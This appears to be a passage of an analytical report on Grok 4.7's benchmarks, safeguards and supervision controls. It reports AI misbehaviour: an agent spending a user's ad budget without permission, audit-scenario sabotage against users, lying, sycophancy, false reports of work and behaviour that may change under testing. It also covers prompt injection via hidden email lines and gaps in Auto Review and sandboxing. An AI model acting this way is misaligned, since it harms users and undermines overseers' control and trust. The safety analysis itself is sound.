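| CursorBench 4.0 | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
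| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| EEBench | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 led clearly in legal work and electrical engineering. It was close to Fable 5.1 on AA-Briefcase, where Fable's 21-point lead means it should win about 53% of comparisons. Grok 4.7 was almost 20 points behind on Terminal-Bench, where it had improved most, so it was still far from the best model for long terminal jobs.

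The choice of rivals favoured Grok somewhat. SpaceXAI left Claude Opus 5 out of this table, although Opus 5 had scored 74.0% on the same version of DeepSWE in August. It also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the newer GPT-6 Astra, which was already available. GPT-6 Astra appears only in separate charts of office work and electrical engineering, including GDPval, where its rating of 1,542 is below both Grok models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1 at the top of both its main indices.

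Grok's advantage was price. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five and eight times Grok 4.7's prices. On CursorBench, SpaceXAI placed Grok 4.7 among the models with the best results for their cost per task. But some rivals use far fewer tokens. Cross reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote about 27,000 output tokens per index task at its highest setting, a third as many as Grok 4.7.

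Competing models have improved quickly since then. Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort scored 31 on version 5.0.2 of Artificial Analysis's index, against a median of 44 for comparable models. In August, using an older version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked the same model, at high effort, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's models. Artificial Analysis now recommends Grok 4.7 to people who look up Grok 4.6 and doesn't mention a Grok 4.8.

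## Safety and supervision during long tasks

An agent can finish a job well and still do something its user had forbidden while doing it. Most of the benchmarks SpaceXAI published for Grok 4.7 score only the finished work, so they wouldn't detect this.

The safety of a model that works alone depends on whether it refuses harmful requests, such as help attacking a hospital's computers. It also depends on whether the model stays within its instructions on legitimate tasks and reports truthfully on what it did. SpaceXAI's published safety claims about Grok 4.7 all concern refusal.

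### When successful work breaks the rules

xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a guide for Grok Bot users, includes a sample request about an advertising campaign. The user wants the agent to reconcile the campaign's data and draft a budget change, but not to change the campaign or message the agency.

Suppose the agent finds that one advert brings in customers at half the cost of the others. It moves $2,000 a day to that advert, reloads the page to confirm the new budget has saved, and sees sales rise overnight. In the morning it reports all of this accurately. The agent checked its work, but it spent the user's money without permission. A misuse safeguard wouldn't have prevented this, because nobody asked for anything harmful.

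Progress evaluation could easily miss the problem, since moving the budget looked like progress. An output review that goes back to the full request might catch it, but only after the money was gone. Preventing the mistake requires comparing each action with the user's limits before the agent takes it. More checking can even cause a violation, for example if the agent sends the agency a test message to make sure its draft displays properly.

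Longer jobs also give an agent more chances to overstep. If it oversteps on one action in 1,000, the chance of at least one violation is about 2% in a job of 20 actions and about 26% in a job of 300.

### Safeguards against misuse

In the launch post, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.7 has an "entirely new safeguard stack". Grok 4.6's safeguards were training to refuse dangerous requests, standing instructions and, in some products, filters that screen what users type. SpaceXAI hasn't explained what it replaced. It called Grok 4.7 the strongest model it had tested on refusals and on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), but gave no figures for either.

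The post includes two misuse scores. Grok 4.7 scored highest on a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio, with 62.4%, though SpaceXAI doesn't explain what the percentage measures. On version 0.3 of HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own cybersecurity benchmark, the model let through 3.3% of risky dual-use prompts. A dual-use prompt, such as a request for code that exploits a known flaw, could serve an attacker or a defender.

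Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of such requests and Grok 4.5 with 7.8%, but both were tested on version 0.2 of the benchmark. The new safeguards may have halved the rate, or the new version of the benchmark may contain easier cases. A model can also lower this rate by refusing more requests of all kinds. In August, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 refused none of the benchmark's harmless tasks. In September, it wrote only that Grok 4.7 rarely blocks legitimate security work.

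Grok 4.6's jailbreak results depended heavily on the test. Its compliance with SpaceXAI's standard set of jailbreaks fell to 0.04%, from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but its compliance on another set, StrongREJECT, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. When SpaceXAI tried jailbreaks that unfold over a long conversation, 1.0% of them worked. That test is especially relevant to long tasks, because an attacker could split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps. SpaceXAI has published no such result for Grok 4.7.

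*Prompt injection* can turn a legitimate job into a harmful one. An outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. In the campaign example, a supplier's email might contain a hidden line telling the agent to forward the customer list. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives a success rate of 33% for such attacks on AgentDojo, a public test. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards have no section on prompt injection, and the Grok 4.7 post doesn't mention it. This omission is serious because SpaceXAI trained the model for an assistant that reads email and browses the web.

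### Honesty and staying within instructions

The launch post for Grok 4.7 includes no tests for unauthorised actions, deception or false reporting, and it doesn't link to a model card. The newest Grok card that turns up in searches is for Grok 4.6, though a Grok 4.7 card may exist that search engines haven't indexed. For now, the best evidence comes from earlier models.

| Behaviour | Grok 4.20 (April) | Grok 4.5 (July) | Grok 4.6 (August) |
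|---|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure | 27% | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Giving up a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one | 4% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Honest reports of work done (higher is better) | No test | 84.0% | No test |
| Sabotage in extreme scenarios | 14% against users, 4% against xAI | No test | No test |
| Breaking a user's limits on an ordinary job | No test | No test | No test |

The first row comes from versions of the MASK benchmark. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, asks it separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. Most of the fall from 27% in April to 0.67% in July can't be counted as progress, because SpaceXAI changed the grading in between and stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. The second row also compares different sycophancy tests.

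Grok 4.6 lied almost three times as often as Grok 4.5 on the same version of MASK, though its rate was still low. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of questions, and with fewer than about 670 per model, the difference would be less than two standard errors. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model becomes more honest as it gets better at long tasks.

All of these scores are well within SpaceXAI's own release limit. The Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (xAI, 2025) requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. Grok 4 would have passed with its rate of 43% on the version used for Grok 4.20. The framework has no numerical limit for unauthorised actions or false reports of work, though the company wrote that it planned to add more thresholds.

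MASK also tests statements in a conversation, not what an agent does over several hours, so a model that tells the truth under pressure could still change the campaign budget.

FalseClaimBench, an internal test in the July card for Grok 4.5, measures the problem more directly. SpaceXAI compared what the agent claimed to have done with the final state of its files, and scored the honesty of the report. Grok 4.5 scored 84.0%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 59.0%. The 19-point lead gave SpaceXAI a good reason to repeat the test for Grok 4.6, but the company left it out of the next card and hasn't explained why.

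The August card has one coding benchmark that partly measures restraint, FrontierCode. It scores whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code, and one criterion is whether the agent stayed within the scope of the task. Grok 4.6 scored 61.3% and Grok 4.5 scored 56.6%. The score also includes correctness and style, so Grok 4.6 could have scored higher without staying within scope any better.

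### What the Grok 4.20 card measured

The Grok 4.20 card had a section on *loss of control*, meaning harm that comes from a model's own tendencies rather than a user's bad intentions. xAI tested for lying, sycophancy and overconfidence. To measure overconfidence, it asked the model to state how sure it was of its answers to very hard questions. The typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 19 percentage points, down from 58 for Grok 4.

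xAI also ran an automated audit, in which another AI system built detailed scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. In the sabotage scenarios, the model had wide powers and found evidence that the people it worked for were doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of these scenarios, compared with 23% for Grok 4.

Many people would want the model to do something about the village, but the result matters for ordinary work because it shows that the model sometimes follows its own judgement instead of its instructions. However, an agent that moves an advertising budget is trying to help its user rather than rebelling, and the card has no test of this kind of overreach.

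When the developer's standing instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, twice the rate of Grok 4. xAI attributed the increase to the model's improved ability to follow such instructions. Developers therefore need to test separately whether a model respects its limits and whether it refuses harmful requests, because a good result on one doesn't establish the other.

Grok 4.20's output mentioned a possible test in 9% of the audit scenarios. xAI acknowledged that the model could have recognised other scenarios as tests without mentioning it. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the audit understates the risk in real work.

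### Whether SpaceXAI documents its models poorly

The news site Forkast made the sharpest criticism of SpaceXAI's disclosures on 13 August, the day after Grok 4.6 came out. Its article *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) argued that the company had released a second model in a row without a model card, and that without one, developers couldn't predict how the model would behave on long tasks.

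| Model | Release | Date on the model card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | None found |

The dates don't support Forkast's claim. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the Grok 4.5 launch six days before the date on its card, so that card was late, but it was a month old by the time Forkast wrote. The Grok 4.6 card is dated the day of the launch. SpaceXAI may have put it online a little later or made it hard to find, which would explain the mistake.

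The Grok 4.6 card has pages of detailed data on safeguards, so Forkast was also wrong to say there was none. But its complaint about autonomous behaviour is well founded. The section on the model's own behaviour takes up about two of the card's roughly 40 pages and contains only the tests of lying and sycophancy. The Grok 4.20 card covered much more of this in eight pages.

The complaint is stronger for Grok 4.7. In *Trust & Safety*, xAI promises a detailed card for each frontier model, covering its capabilities, limitations and safety tests. More than ten weeks after launch, no card was easy to find for Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI advertises as working longer. The company has been late before. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticised the missing card for Grok 4, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated about a month later.

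Anthropic has published much more about its own models. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* describes a 232-page document released in April 2026, on the same day as the model. The document covers tests of capability and misuse, as well as alignment testing, which examines whether a model's own behaviour matches what people intend. A developer choosing a model for unsupervised work would at least find that question addressed, though the document's length alone proves little.

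SpaceXAI could test whether Grok 4.7 stays within set limits by giving it a hundred ordinary jobs, each with a clear limit and a tempting shortcut that breaks it. The company would count the violations and how many of them the model disclosed in its report. Running short and long versions of each job would show whether the model breaks limits more often on longer tasks.

In the August card, SpaceXAI also warns that Grok 4.6 isn't intended for high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, law and finance without human oversight and expert checks. The Grok 4.5 and 4.20 cards have nearly the same sentence, so it isn't a response to a particular test result. The Grok 4.7 launch post has no such warning, although it advertises the model's scores in legal work and clinical reasoning. It is safer to assume that the limit still applies to Grok 4.7.

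### Supervising Grok Bot

Users can limit an agent's actions even when they can't predict them. In Grok Bot, the main control is Auto Review, which is on by default. xAI's *Grok Bot security* describes it as a separate model that checks risky actions before they run, including commands, use of connected apps and the launch of other agents. It can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user.

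In the campaign example, Auto Review should compare the budget change with the user's request and block the change. Only the user's own messages count as requests, so a hidden instruction in an email shouldn't authorise anything. If Auto Review refers an action to the user, a card in the chat shows the action, and the user can allow it once, deny it or always allow similar actions.

This makes the agent safer but less autonomous. A card from a chat request waits until the user answers, so an overnight job could stop at 11 p.m. and still be waiting the next morning. A card from a scheduled routine expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot doesn't take the action.

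Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of unauthorised actions and wrongly stops 2% of legitimate ones. For the agent that oversteps once in 1,000 actions, the chance of a violation getting through in a 300-action job falls from 26% to about 1.5%, but the user has to answer about six unnecessary cards. Someone who gets six every night may start pressing "Always allow" without reading them. xAI's guides give no figures for how often Auto Review makes either mistake.

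Auto Review also has gaps. It doesn't check most changes to settings or what a Bot writes to its memory. If the user has saved a payment card, the Bot can fill it in at checkout without a separate approval each time. xAI warns against using separate Bots to keep projects apart, because all of a user's Bots share one cloud computer with the same files and logins.

Administrators on the Enterprise plan can make Auto Review compulsory and limit which websites and services a Bot can reach. By default, a Bot can reach everything. An approved list of destinations doesn't cover all connected apps unless the administrator turns on a second setting, so a company could block a service's website but leave its app connection open.

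Logs are also limited to Enterprise customers. The standard audit log records events such as who created a Bot, but not each action the Bot took. A separate setting records those actions and keeps them for 90 days, but it is off by default. Without it, a manager reconstructing an overnight job has to rely more heavily on the Bot's own account, which is unreliable because agents often misreport their work.

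These controls apply whichever model is running, which might not be Grok 4.7. Grok Bot selects a model for each request, sometimes one from another company, and users can't override the selection. Tech Dev Notes recorded the first version of the security guide on 3 September, three weeks after Forkast's criticism. SpaceXAI has since documented Grok Bot's controls in far more detail than Grok 4.7's behaviour.

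### Permissions in Grok Build

Grok Build, the terminal coding agent, has two layers of control. *Permissions* determine whether a tool call runs, and a *sandbox* limits which files and network connections an approved command can use.

According to xAI's *Permissions* (2026), the agent by default asks before doing anything the user hasn't already allowed. In auto mode, a classifier approves calls it classifies as safe. In always-approve mode, everything runs unless a rule forbids it. Users can write their own rules, and a rule that denies an action always overrides one that allows it.

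A user can easily allow too much by copying one of the guide's sample rules, which permits every command that begins with `git`, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Most of these commands are harmless, but `git push` sends the changes to a shared repository. Grok Build normally asks before a push, even if the user once chose "always allow", but a written rule like this one removes that protection. The user could find the agent's unfinished work in the team's code the next morning. Adding a rule that denies `git push` would prevent this.

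The sandbox is off by default. xAI's *Sandbox* (2026) describes a profile for normal development that stops the agent from changing files outside the project, apart from temporary files and its own settings. Under this profile, the agent can still read files elsewhere, including saved passwords and keys, and its commands can use the network. The strictest profile blocks most of this access, but on a Mac it doesn't stop commands from using the network.

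Approval also depends on seeing what the agent is about to do. eWeek's *Grok Build 1.0 Adds Full Command Previews as AI Agent Workflows Scale* (2026) reports that permission prompts have shown the complete script since 7 August. It also reports a failure unrelated to the model's judgement. In July a researcher found that an earlier version of Grok Build was sending users' entire code repositories, including their history, to cloud storage. SpaceXAI stopped the uploads and later said it had deleted the data, but eWeek could cite no outside audit confirming this. Permission prompts cover the model's tool calls, so they may offer no protection when the harness itself sends the data.

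Asking a person to approve each action also becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Grok Build can split a large job among 128 agents by default and up to 1,024. If each of 128 agents asked for approval ten times, the user would face 1,280 prompts. For jobs of that size, the user has to set firm limits on access to files, credentials and the network before the work starts.
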